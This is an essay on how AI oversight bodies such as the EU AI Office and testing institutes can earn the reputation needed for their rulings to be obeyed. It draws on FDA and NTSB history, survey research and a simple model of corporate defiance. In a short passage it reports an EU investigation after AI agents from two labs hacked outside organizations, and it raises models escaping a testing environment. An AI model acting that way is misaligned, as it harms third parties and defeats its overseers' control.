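# How AI oversight bodies can build the organizational reputation needed to make rulings stick

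## AI oversight bodies and what it takes for a ruling to stick

An AI oversight body is an organization that judges AI systems or the companies that develop them. A ruling is its decision about what someone may or may not do, or a formal finding that it expects others to act on. A ruling sticks when people follow it and nobody reverses or evades it.

An oversight body needs other people's cooperation, as well as legal power, to make a ruling stick. A legislature can give a regulator the right to order a model off the market, but the company still has to take the model down, judges have to uphold the order if the company appeals, and ministers have to leave it alone. Political scientists who study government agencies argue that much of this cooperation depends on the agency's organizational reputation, meaning what these people believe about it. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government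 at Harvard, developed the idea largely through a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell to Americans.

AI oversight bodies fall into three main kinds. A regulator makes binding decisions under a statute. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, does this for the most capable models. A public testing institute examines models and reports what it finds. The UK AI Security Institute is one, and its findings have effect only as far as developers and governments choose to act on them. A company sets up or pays for an internal review board to judge its own products or decisions. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who can hold back a model's release.

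### What the EU AI Office can order

The AI Office has the widest legal powers of these examples. The AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, gives it powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which companies use to build chatbots and agents. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026.

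*Article 91* of the Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information. If these are not enough to tell whether a provider is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help and can ask for access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules from July 2026, allows that access to include the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

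The Commission's heaviest measures are in Article 93, which lets it "request" that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds documents or refuses access. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. In urgent cases, the July rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, an infringement.

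In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office calls technical dialogue with providers "a first tool of choice" and says it may turn to its formal powers where dialogue falls short. If a provider offers commitments during such a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The scheme still has a gap, because Article 101 caps the fine for ignoring a recall. In purely financial terms, a provider that earns far more than 3% of its turnover from selling the model in Europe could pay the fine and keep selling, at least until the next fine.

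### Four ways a ruling can fail

A company may disobey a ruling. "Simply issuing a decision against a company is not always enough," a spokesperson for the privacy group noyb told the investigative outlet Solomon (2025). Clearview AI, an American company that markets facial-recognition tools mainly to police, has disobeyed European data protection authorities for years. They have fined it about €100 million since 2021, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company left most of the decisions uncontested and the fines unpaid, and that a company with no physical presence in the EU is difficult to compel. Italy's regulator fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete Italians' data. Three years later,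 the fine was unpaid, the data was still on Clearview's servers, and a member of the authority was seeking American help just to notify the company officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

Clearview is an extreme case, since the large AI developers have European customers to lose. The AI Act's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but European privacy law applied to Clearview too. A developer with no European office that lets anyone download its model would be in much the same position as Clearview, and a recall order could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

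Courts can also undo a ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all Commission decisions under the Act and may cancel, reduce or increase a fine, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble. Companies already have possible arguments for a challenge. The Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organizations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers are contesting the Act's reach. The emergency power to keep a model off the market also looks open to challenge. It appears in the July procedural rules but not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101, so a provider subject to it could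 argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislature had not granted.

Sometimes the threat to a ruling comes from the oversight body's own superiors. In a government the superior is a minister or a politically appointed head of the agency, and in a company it is the chief executive or the board. A well-known example is the FDA's handling of Plan B, a contraceptive pill taken after sex. According to Henry Miller, a former FDA official, then-commissioner Lester Crawford overruled a decision to approve its sale without a prescription, against both the data and the consensus within the agency. Miller gives this account in *Drug Kingpin*, a hostile review of Carpenter's book on the FDA, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He also alleges that an earlier commissioner, David Kessler, took orders from above about which products to hurry and which to delay. Such interference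 is harder to trace than Crawford's because it happens before there is a ruling to overturn.

Finally, a company can comply in form only. Christoph warns that enforcement of the AI Act might produce paperwork that satisfies the law but contains no usable safety information. A provider could answer every question in a long report and still leave the evaluators unable to tell whether the model is dangerous. Of the four failures, this is the hardest for an outsider to notice, because the paperwork looks complete. The Commission's July rules suggest that its officials expect this kind of compliance. Providers may not restrict access with technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation, and the Commission can reopen a closed case if a provider breaks its commitments or turns out to have supplied misleading information.

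### Organizational reputation and its audiences

Carpenter's standard definition of organizational reputation is "a set of beliefs about an organization's capacities, intentions, history, and mission". *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) places these beliefs in a network of multiple audiences. An audience is a group whose beliefs about an oversight body affect its power. Some audiences, such as courts, legislators and ministers, can act on the body directly, while others, such as regulated companies and the public, are affected by its decisions. The AI Office's audiences would include model providers, the Court of Justice, national governments, the 60 independent experts on its Scientific Panel, firms that build products on other companies' models, and its own staff.

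An oversight body rarely has one reputation, because each audience forms its own beliefs about it. Safety researchers may think the AI Office is timid while a start-up thinks it is reckless, and a step that reassures the researchers will probably alarm the start-up. Agencies therefore have to choose whose demands to meet. In *Reputation and bureaucratic politics*, a survey of the research that followed Carpenter's work, Rimkutė (2022) concedes that scholars still know little about how agencies make this choice.

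Carpenter also splits reputation by content, into four dimensions. Each corresponds to something that an audience might ask about the body:

- Performative reputation is the belief that the body does its job effectively: does it get its decisions right?
- Technical reputation is the belief that the body has the expertise and methods its decisions require: could it get them right other than by luck?
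- Procedural reputation is the belief that the body follows fair, lawful and known procedures: did it reach this decision in the proper way?
- Moral reputation is the belief that the body has integrity and protects the people it should: whose side is it on?

The moral question includes the suspicion of capture, where a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. The performative question covers more than accuracy. Rimkutė also includes whether the body seems strong and assertive enough to make companies do what it wants.

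An oversight body can have a strong reputation on one dimension and a weak one on another. A new testing institute may employ the best evaluators in the world but have almost no performative reputation, because nobody has yet seen whether its warnings come true. An agency that reaches the right answer by breaking its own rules improves its performative reputation but damages its procedural one.

### Trust, legitimacy, fear and publicity

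Reputation is easy to confuse with trust and legitimacy. Trust is the willingness to rely on an oversight body. A hospital that deploys a model because a testing institute found it safe is trusting the institute. Another hospital may think just as well of the institute but trust it less, running its own tests because the stakes are high. Legitimacy is the body's accepted right to decide. People who lose a lawsuit may think the judge is a fool and still accept that the decision was the judge's to make. Rimkutė treats legitimacy as something a good reputation can bring, but a body can have either without the other.

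Fear of penalties is the expectation that defying a ruling will leave one worse off than obeying it. Publicity is the attention a body attracts and the account it gives of itself. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), took the remark as a new step in public. How this publicity affects the Office's reputation depends on what providers and others conclude from it and from what the Office does next. *The Law of Reputation and the Interest of the Audience* (2011), a law-review article, similarly argues that people and firms control many of the facts and statements that go into their reputation, but the community makes the judgment.

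Suppose a parliament creates a Model Safety Authority and lets it fine developers 5% of their turnover. Within two years, the Authority has fined three developers, announcing each fine at a televised press conference, and every developer is afraid of it. But engineers know that its main safety test is a fixed list of questions that any competent team can train a model to pass, and university researchers say so openly.

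The Authority has plenty of publicity. It has legitimacy, because parliament set it up and the developers accept that it may rule on their models. It has very little trust, because no hospital or insurer that has talked to an engineer will rely on its certificates. It also has a reputation for being tough and not knowing what it is doing.

Fear partly overlaps with reputation. The belief that the Authority will punish defiance is part of its reputation under Carpenter's definition, because it is a belief about the Authority's capacities and intentions. Rimkutė's reading of the performative dimension explicitly includes it. But fear rests on that one belief, and it influences only the people the Authority can punish.

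If the Authority then orders a developer to withdraw a model until it passes the test, the developer will probably train the model on the list of questions and resubmit it, no safer than before, rather than openly disobey. It may also appeal, with the university researchers as witnesses, or ask the minister to step in. The judge and the minister have nothing to fear from fines on developers, so they will uphold the ruling only if they believe that the Authority understands AI models. Its record of heavy fines gives them no reason to believe that.

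### Where the theory came from

Carpenter set out the theory in two histories. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) covers US executive agencies between 1862 and 1928, and *Reputation and Power* (2010) covers the FDA's regulation of medicines. His 2012 article with George Krause applied the idea to public administration in general.

Reputation theory competed with theories that explained an agency's behaviour by the influence of a single group. In principal–agent theory, that group is the politicians who create and fund the agency. In capture theory it is the regulated industry, and in public interest theory it is those who campaign for the public good. Carpenter advised anyone trying to explain a regulator to "look at the audience, and look at the threats", which might come from any of these groups or from scientists, judges or the press. Some evidence suggests that politicians,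 at least, do not always get their way. Rimkutė cites a 2007 study of US agencies' economic forecasts, in which Krause and Kevin Corder found that stable agencies with a reputation for competence to protect tended to resist political pressure, while less stable ones were more likely to skew their forecasts to suit politicians.

Miller, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that Carpenter thinks too well of regulators. In Miller's experience, they pursue bigger budgets and wider responsibilities, and they fear approving a harmful drug far more than delaying a useful one. Approving a harmful drug exposes an official to the press and congressional hearings, whereas delaying a useful one usually brings no complaints, so officials delay. This is a good objection to the idea that agencies which look after their reputations will serve the public. It weakens Carpenter's theory itself much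 less, because he would predict that officials who fear a scandal will respond to the audience that can hurt them.

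## The argument that reputation makes rulings stick

The argument that reputation makes rulings stick has three premises:

1. Audiences hold beliefs about an oversight body along several dimensions, such as its competence and its fairness.
2. These beliefs change whether an audience obeys, supports or fights the body's rulings.
3. The body can influence the beliefs by its own conduct.

Any of these could be false even if the others were true. If people simply like or dislike a regulator, without judging its methods and integrity separately, the regulator cannot work on Carpenter's four dimensions one at a time. Companies might have detailed opinions about a regulator and still obey it only because of the fines. And if beliefs affect obedience but come from newspapers and politicians regardless of what the regulator does, the theory may explain past rulings but is no use to a new AI oversight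 body.

### Directive, gatekeeping and conceptual power

Carpenter divides a regulator's power into three kinds. Directive power is the power to command, for example by ordering a recall or imposing a fine. Gatekeeping power is the power to withhold a permission a company needs, as the FDA can with new medicines. Conceptual power is the power to set the terms in which people in a field think. In the 1960s the FDA wrote rules that described the testing of a new drug in three phases, and researchers and investors worldwide now talk about "phase 3" trials, even for drugs the FDA will never review.

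An oversight body needs other people's help to put its rulings into effect, and its reputation influences how much help it gets. Judges who respect a regulator are more likely to uphold its orders. A company that expects this may decide not to appeal, or may comply before the regulator issues an order. The AI Office's preference for technical dialogue depends on this expectation, because a provider will offer real commitments in a private meeting only if it thinks that a formal order would otherwise follow and would survive a challenge.

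A gatekeeper needs less help making its rulings stick, because the product stays off the market until the gatekeeper approves it. But applicants and people who want the product may press politicians to speed up the process or weaken the rules, and a good reputation helps the gatekeeper keep refusing. It also gives companies a reason to run better studies, because they expect reviewers to spot weak ones. AI oversight bodies have little gatekeeping power so far. A provider can normally release a general-purpose model in the EU without asking the AI Office first, though the emergency measure in the July rules is an exception. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a gatekeeper inside a company.

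Conceptual power depends most on reputation. A statute can define "systemic risk", but engineers will use the definition among themselves only if they think the people who wrote it understood the subject. Conceptual power is also the power most available to a body that cannot issue orders. If developers adopt the UK AI Security Institute's tests as the normal way to find out whether a model is dangerous, the Institute influences decisions it never hears about. A regulator that later bases an order on those tests can defend it more easily, because the company's own experts already use the tests.

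### A model of the decision to defy

A small model shows where reputation enters a company's calculation. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that an oversight body orders a company to withdraw an AI model, and that the company cares only about money. Five quantities matter:

- C is the cost of obeying.
- L is the cost of litigating.
- R is what the company loses when customers and staff leave because it is defying the body.
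- F is the fine.
- s is the chance that the ruling survives the courts and the politicians.

Obeying costs C. Defying costs L and R for certain and, if the ruling survives, the fine as well as the cost of obeying after all. The company therefore gains by defying when

C > L + R + s(F + C)

which is the same as saying that it obeys only if s is greater than (C − L − R) / (F + C).

Let C be 100, F 60 and L 5, in millions of euros. If no customer or employee cares about the ruling, R is 0 and the threshold is 95/160, or about 0.59. The company obeys only if it thinks the ruling has more than a 59% chance of surviving. If defiance would cost it €30 million in lost customers and staff, R is 30 and the threshold falls to 65/160, or about 0.41.

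Reputation works through both s and R. Respect among judges and ministers raises s. R rises because a hospital that trusts the body will stop buying a model the body has condemned, and some engineers will not want to work for a company that ignores a credible safety warning. R can also be negative, because customers who think the body is foolish or captured by a competitor may reward a company for defying it.

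The model also shows how reputation compares with fines. Suppose s is 0.5 and R is 0. Defying the ruling then costs the company 85, which is less than 100, so it defies. The legislature could raise the cost of defiance to 115 by doubling the fine to 120. A reputation that led customers and staff worth 30 to leave would have the same effect as that extra 60 in fines, because the company loses them whether or not the ruling survives in court, but pays the fine only if it does. The worse a body's prospects in court, the less its fines deter companies and the more it depends on what customers and staff think.

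Because of the gap in the AI Act, a company can pay the fine for ignoring a recall and keep selling. The cost of obeying then drops out of the brackets, and the company gains by defying when C > L + R + sF. With the same numbers, defying even a ruling that was certain to survive would cost only 65, so the company would obey only if R were above 35. If a body has no legal power, as with a public testing institute, there is no fine and nothing to litigate, so a company acts on its findings only if R is greater than C. Companies are therefore likely to accept only the body's cheap recommendations.

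The model treats obedience as all or nothing, so it leaves out companies that comply only on paper. It also leaves out the money a company can earn while an appeal drags on, which makes defiance more attractive, and the possibility that a company obeys because its managers think the body is right. In practice, a company does not know s and has to guess it, based partly on what it thinks judges and ministers believe.

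### Do people judge a body on several dimensions?

The European Chemicals Agency checks the safety information that companies submit about their chemicals and can make decisions that bind those companies. Overman, Busuioc and Wood (2020), in *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies*, studied the agency to test whether people hold Carpenter's four kinds of belief. They wrote 41 statements, about ten for each kind, and asked people who deal with the agency or have an interest in its work how far they agreed. The agency supplied the list of about 2,100 names. 361 people answered the first survey, in September 2017, and 347 answered the second, later that year. About half of the respondents worked in manufacturing.

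The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. If people judge an agency's expertise separately from its effectiveness, their answers about expertise should rise and fall together, partly independently of their other answers. The first survey produced three groups instead of four: performative, moral and procedural. The technical statements mixed with the performative and procedural ones, and the researchers dropped them.

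The second survey gave a less clear result. The correlations between the three dimensions were between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 would mean they were the same thing. Overman and colleagues cut the questionnaire to seven statements, which brought the highest correlation down to 0.87, still above 0.85, a common upper limit for calling two things distinct. It fell to 0.83 only when they limited the analysis to the 203 people who were in contact with the agency at least once a year. They concluded that people who deal with an agency regularly judge it on separate dimensions, while everyone else has a single overall image of it.

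This is plausible, but the margin is small. Even among people in regular contact with the agency, those who thought it effective nearly always thought well of its morals too. The researchers also acknowledge that they removed statements that fitted more than one dimension. That is a reasonable way to build a questionnaire, but it makes the dimensions look more separate than they probably are in most people's minds.

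Danbee Lee and Gregg Van Ryzin surveyed citizens about three public agencies and found no separate dimensions of reputation. According to Overman and colleagues, their questions formed one consistent scale from good reputation to bad. This fits the idea that contact matters, since most citizens have little to do with most agencies.

A South Korean survey fits it less well. *Measuring the multidimensional reputation of a medicines regulatory agency* (Son, 2025) put 40 statements to 1,000 members of the public, most of whom have presumably never dealt with the regulator. Son dropped nearly half of the statements because too many people answered "do not know" or chose the neutral option. The rest formed three groups, but different ones from those in Helsinki. Technical competence was separate from performance, and morality no longer had its own group. The one remaining moral statement, about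 whether the agency's mission is the right one, joined the procedural group.

Overman and colleagues had argued that the technical dimension was missing because a chemicals regulator must be expert to do its job well, so people find it hard to tell its performance and expertise apart. But a medicines regulator is just as technical, and the Korean public did tell them apart. The difference may come from Son's method, a form of factor analysis that treats the groups of statements as unrelated and so cannot show how much they overlap. The analysis also left out the 248 people who answered "do not know" to any of the remaining statements.

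Audiences may divide up reputation differently. *Organizational Reputation and Staff Retention in the Constitutional Autonomous Agencies in Mexico* (Bustos Pérez, 2021) compared two audiences of the same agencies and found that they perceived the dimensions of reputation differently.

The premise therefore holds in a weaker form than Carpenter's. Some people have more than one belief about a regulator, but nobody has shown that these beliefs fall into exactly four kinds, or that the same kinds appear everywhere. The four dimensions are still useful as a checklist. Developers and outside evaluators will probably judge an AI oversight body's methods separately from its motives. Most voters and many legislators will have a single impression of the body, so a scandal about its procedures could also make them doubt its technical findings.

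### What the NTSB achieves without legal force

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a good test of whether beliefs change behaviour, because it cannot compel anyone to act on its findings. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. It then recommends changes to whoever could prevent a repeat, such as a manufacturer, an airline or a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) credits the agency's "reputation for objectivity and thoroughness" for the many safety features that began as NTSB recommendations. An agency asking for money is likely to say this, but the record gives the claim some support.

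According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the Board closed 113 recommendations that year with an acceptable result and 12 with an unacceptable one, an acceptance rate of 90%. NTSB's web page *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 and 9 for the same year, a rate of 88%. Both rates cover only that year's closures. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists a rate between 80% and 83% for every year from 1988 to 2008.

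These rates depend on how the Board counts. Under the NTSB's *Status Definitions*, it closes a recommendation as acceptable when a recipient indicates in its response that it has completed suitable action. The Board therefore grades the success of its own advice, largely from what recipients report.

The rates also leave out every recommendation still open, and the Board can keep a refused recommendation open for years while it presses the recipient to reconsider. In 2019 it asked the FAA to define "aerial work" in its regulations, so that operators could not escape stricter rules by reading the term loosely. The FAA preferred to rely on guidance to its own staff. The Board recorded a final refusal only in 2025, when the FAA had made clear it would do nothing more. The table shows how much the open cases matter, using the NTSB's figures for the federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard.

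| Recipient | Closed in 2025, acceptable | Closed in 2025, unacceptable | Still open at the end of 2025, response unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| US Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| All federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

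The railroad and highway agencies have perfect acceptance rates for 2025 when only closed recommendations are counted, but together they had 100 open recommendations on which the Board considered their response unacceptable. Journalists who counted differently got much worse results. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism center's analysis, which found that the railroad agency had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations made to the FAA since 2000 were either refused or replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash.

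The Board had issued 15,682 recommendations by September 2025, and 1,143 of them, about 7%, were still open. Even if nobody ever acts on those, and the old rate of about 82% holds for the others, roughly three-quarters of all its recommendations would have led to acceptable action, which is a high share for a body that cannot fine anyone.

Reputation is only one possible reason that recipients follow the NTSB's recommendations. Another is that many are cheap to follow. In 2022 a floatplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board, after part of its tail control came apart in flight. The NTSB asked the manufacturer for clearer maintenance instructions, and the manufacturer revised its manual and sent operators a notice. Expensive recommendations are followed less often. The NTSB has urged several times over two decades that aircraft carry ADS-B In, which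 shows pilots nearby aircraft. The FAA has not required it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The model predicts this pattern for a body without legal power. The NTSB's reputation seems to be worth more to recipients than the cost of rewriting a manual, but less than the cost of re-equipping thousands of aircraft.

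The Board also chooses what to ask for. It sends recommendations to the organizations best placed to act, and its staff try to make them practical, holding about 60 meetings with recipients in 2025. A body that asks mostly for things it can get will have a high acceptance rate regardless of its reputation. Recipients may also fear legal action by others. An airline that ignores a published warning could face a lawsuit after the next crash, or an order from the FAA. The legal risk partly depends on the NTSB's reputation, because a jury would hold the warning against the airline only if the jurors took the NTSB seriously.

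Finally, people may be reacting to the accident rather than to the body that investigated it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The Board issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. It issued 50 more when it finished the investigation a year after the crash, and the response to these has been slower. In July 2026 the Board's chair complained that many of the safety gaps were no closer to a solution (Homendy 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The FAA told The Air Current that it had fully addressed seven of the nearly three dozen recommendations it had received and planned to fully address more than half by the end of 2027. The Board's reputation can hardly have changed much between the two sets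 of recommendations, so something else, such as cost, difficulty or fading public attention, must explain most of the difference in speed.

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would require ADS-B In on many aircraft, but the House had still not voted on it two months later. When a senator asked Homendy whether Congress should make the collision recommendations legal requirements, she said yes, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). The Board's standing probably helped get its recommendation into a bill, though two decades of good standing had not been enough to get the equipment into cockpits.

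A public testing institute for AI should expect much the same. If it asks a developer to fix a specific fault before release, the developer will probably agree. If it asks for a six-month delay while competitors release their models, the institute will need either customers who refuse to buy without its approval or a government willing to turn its advice into an order.

### How much research links reputation to obedience

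Few researchers have studied the link directly. Bustos Pérez reviewed 119 articles and seven books on the reputation of public organizations. Of the articles, 53 examined reputation's effects. Three of these studied its effect on an agency's autonomy, two on bureaucratic power and two on regulatory compliance. Many more dealt with how agencies communicate, cooperate or manage risks. Forty-four of the 53 treated reputation as a benefit, or as something that could help or harm, and only nine focused on bad or neutral reputations. The central claim that a good reputation brings power has therefore been tested much less than its popularity suggests, at least up to 2020, when the review ends.

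*A reputational perspective on structural reforms* (Boon, Wynen and colleagues, 2024) later tested part of this argument. It compared newspaper coverage of 14 agencies of the Flemish government in Belgium from 2000 to 2015 with the government's decisions to reorganize agencies, using a language model trained to detect whether articles blamed or praised an agency. More negative coverage made a reorganization more likely, up to a point beyond which it became less likely again. Positive coverage made no difference, although scholars of reputation widely assume that a good reputation protects an agency from political interference. The study looked at what happened to agencies, not to their rulings, and newspaper coverage is an imperfect measure of what ministers think. Even so, it suggests that an oversight body may gain more from avoiding a bad reputation than from improving a good one.

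The evidence on staff is more favourable. Bustos Pérez also surveyed employees of five Mexican agencies and found that a positive reputation mattered when they decided whether to stay. This could be the most practical benefit for an AI oversight body, because AI companies can pay its engineers far more than it can.

An experiment would test obedience more directly. Researchers could show company lawyers the same order to withdraw a model, randomly vary the description of the issuing body's record, and ask whether they would advise an appeal. This would separate the effect of reputation from the effects of the fine and the cost of complying, which the NTSB's record cannot do, although it would measure only what lawyers say they would advise.

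### How far a body controls what people believe

Theorists disagree about whether an organization controls its own reputation. In his review, Bustos Pérez describes three views. Economists tend to treat reputation as the result of signals the organization sends, which it largely controls. Sociologists are more likely to see reputation as a collective impression built from many sources, most of which the organization can't control. Other scholars stress the role of the media and experts who rank organizations.

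Two Dutch studies asked people where an agency's reputation comes from. In *How do regulatory agencies acquire their reputation with their regulatees?*, Fahy and Klijn surveyed 286 people and organizations regulated by ten agencies. Each respondent sorted 24 possible influences on their impression of the agency by importance. On average, respondents gave heavy weight to whether the agency seemed to follow correct procedures, although they differed a good deal. That is encouraging for an oversight body, because it has more control over its procedures than over its press coverage or the next accident.

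Agency staff held different views. Fahy, Klijn and van Erp, in *How do regulatory agencies gain their reputation?*, gave a similar exercise to 205 employees of eight Dutch agencies. The most common views were that reputation comes mainly from good performance, effective communication and media handling, and good customer service. If both groups are right about themselves, an agency could spend heavily on its press office while the companies it regulates judge it by how it handles their cases.

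Both studies rely on people's reports of their own or others' opinions, and those reports may be inaccurate. A company that has just lost a case may call the procedure unfair when it really objects to the result. The studies also measure how people form impressions, not whether they then comply.

Conduct can also change beliefs only so fast. Boon and colleagues cite earlier research that found reputations to be sticky, in that agencies with worse coverage in one period tended to attract more criticism in the following years, while well-regarded agencies tended to attract less. People see a new mistake by a distrusted agency as part of a pattern and excuse a similar mistake by a trusted one. A new AI oversight body has no history to protect it or hold it back, so its early decisions will probably count for more than later ones.

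### The objection that legal power comes first

The strongest objection to this argument is that it reverses cause and effect. An agency that can keep a product off the market will look impressive whatever its staff are like. Companies study its habits, scientists learn its vocabulary and talented people want to work there. Legal power also brings the budget and access to information that make an agency competent. If this is right, reputation is mostly a by-product of power, and a legislature that wants rulings to stick should write a stronger statute and expect reputation to follow.

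Some of the evidence fits the objection at least as well as it fits Carpenter's theory. In the Korean survey, people who rated the medicines regulator's reputation highly also tended to think it had more autonomy and a better budget, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.50. Power might produce reputation, or the reverse. Son measured all of these by asking the same people for their opinions, so the correlations might also arise only because people who like an agency rate everything about it highly. Even the NTSB gets some of its standing from the law. Congress made it responsible for investigating every civil aviation accident, so no rival has the same access to the wreckage and the flight recorders.

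Carpenter's history of American agencies before 1928 provides the best reply to the claim that reputation comes from legal power, because it describes agencies that built their reputations before they gained new powers. The Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, the forerunner of the FDA, began with hardly any power over food companies. Its head, Harvey Wiley, spent more than twenty years publishing tests of adulterated food and building alliances with state chemists, doctors and women's clubs. Congress did not give the bureau a national food and drug law to enforce until 1906. In Carpenter's account, the Post Office also won new programmes, and more freedom to run them, after it had shown that it was capable. The Interior Department dealt with the same Congresses but had no comparable reputation, and it did not win similar programmes or freedom.

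This reply shows that reputation can lead to power, but power almost certainly leads to reputation too. Once the 1906 law was in force, the bureau had inspectors and court cases, and each success gave people another reason to take it seriously. Carpenter also chose cases to help develop a theory, and a historian can easily miss a bureau that built a fine reputation and got nothing for it. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt any estimate of how much reputation matters on its own. It is a weaker reason to think that reputation doesn't matter, because recipients of the NTSB's recommendations act on most of them without being ordered to.

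Unlike Wiley's bureau, the AI Office received its enforcement powers before it had made any ruling by which companies or judges could assess it. If the objection is right, the office's standing should grow more or less automatically as providers get used to dealing with it. On Carpenter's account, much will depend on how it handles its first cases, including its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

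## Performative reputation: a record of right decisions

Performative reputation depends on both acting effectively and being right. People will think an oversight body weak if it correctly finds that a model is dangerous but lets a powerful company talk it out of a ruling, and reckless if it makes companies withdraw safe models.

The FDA earned credit for effective action before it had much chance to build a record of right decisions. In 1937 a company sold a poisonous medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, without testing it properly, and more than 100 people died. The FDA had no power to check medicines before sale, but its staff worked hard to recover what was left from shops and medicine cabinets. A former FDA employee who reviewed Carpenter's history of the agency for the magazine Asterisk counts this recall among the moments that convinced Congress the agency could be trusted with more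 power. In 1938, Congress let the FDA review the safety of medicines before companies could sell them.

### Why good decisions are hard to see

A body that reviews products can err by approving something dangerous or by blocking or delaying something safe. The victims of a bad approval can be identified and can hire lawyers, and journalists can trace the harm back to the decision. People hurt by a delay usually don't know it, because they never had the product and can't tell what it would have done for them.

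Correct decisions are hard to see. If an oversight body makes a developer fix a model that would have helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the attack never happens, and nobody can identify the hospital that was protected. The developer may say that the model was safe all along, and the body will have trouble proving otherwise. A body could therefore be right for years and have little evidence of it, while receiving complaints about delay.

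### Thalidomide

The FDA's best-known success avoided this problem because other countries made the opposite decision. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied for US approval to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The law then allowed Merrell to start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, found the application incomplete and asked for better evidence on how the body absorbed the drug and whether long use was toxic. Each time Merrell sent more material and she judged it inadequate, the 60 days started again.

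In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took thalidomide. She asked Merrell about it, and that spring asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had none that satisfied her. In November a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

Thousands of children in Europe and Australia were born with irreversible defects. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA*, Carpenter calls Kelsey's refusal "the most vivid event" in building the public's belief that the FDA generally "gets it right". By October 1962, a few months after the story reached the press, Congress had given the agency power to judge medicines' effectiveness as well as their safety.

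Kelsey had asked the right question about pregnancy before anyone had published evidence of birth defects. But her evidence concerned nerve damage, and if thalidomide had done nothing worse, few people would remember her. One good refusal is also weak evidence of how often the agency was right. The public seems to have drawn a broad conclusion about the agency from a single case because the harm abroad made it easy to picture what would have happened if she had approved the drug.

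An AI oversight body will rarely have such a comparison. If the AI Office persuades a provider to fix a model before release, the provider will probably sell the same fixed version everywhere, so no one will find out what the original would have done. The Office would have a comparison if it kept a model off the European market while people elsewhere used it. Even then, an attack carried out with the model in another country could hit European computers, and Europeans might conclude that the Office had failed to protect them.

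### Vioxx and the fall in the polls

The painkiller Vioxx damaged the same reputation. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The agency had been slow to act on evidence that had been building for some time. According to Asterisk, the share of Americans who said the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% by 2006.

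Two polls six years apart can't show how much of this fall Vioxx caused. The FDA was also under attack in those years over its handling of Plan B, and politicians hostile to regulation had been criticizing it since the 1990s. But Vioxx probably caused much of the fall, since the poll question was about drug safety and Vioxx was the major drug-safety scandal of those years.

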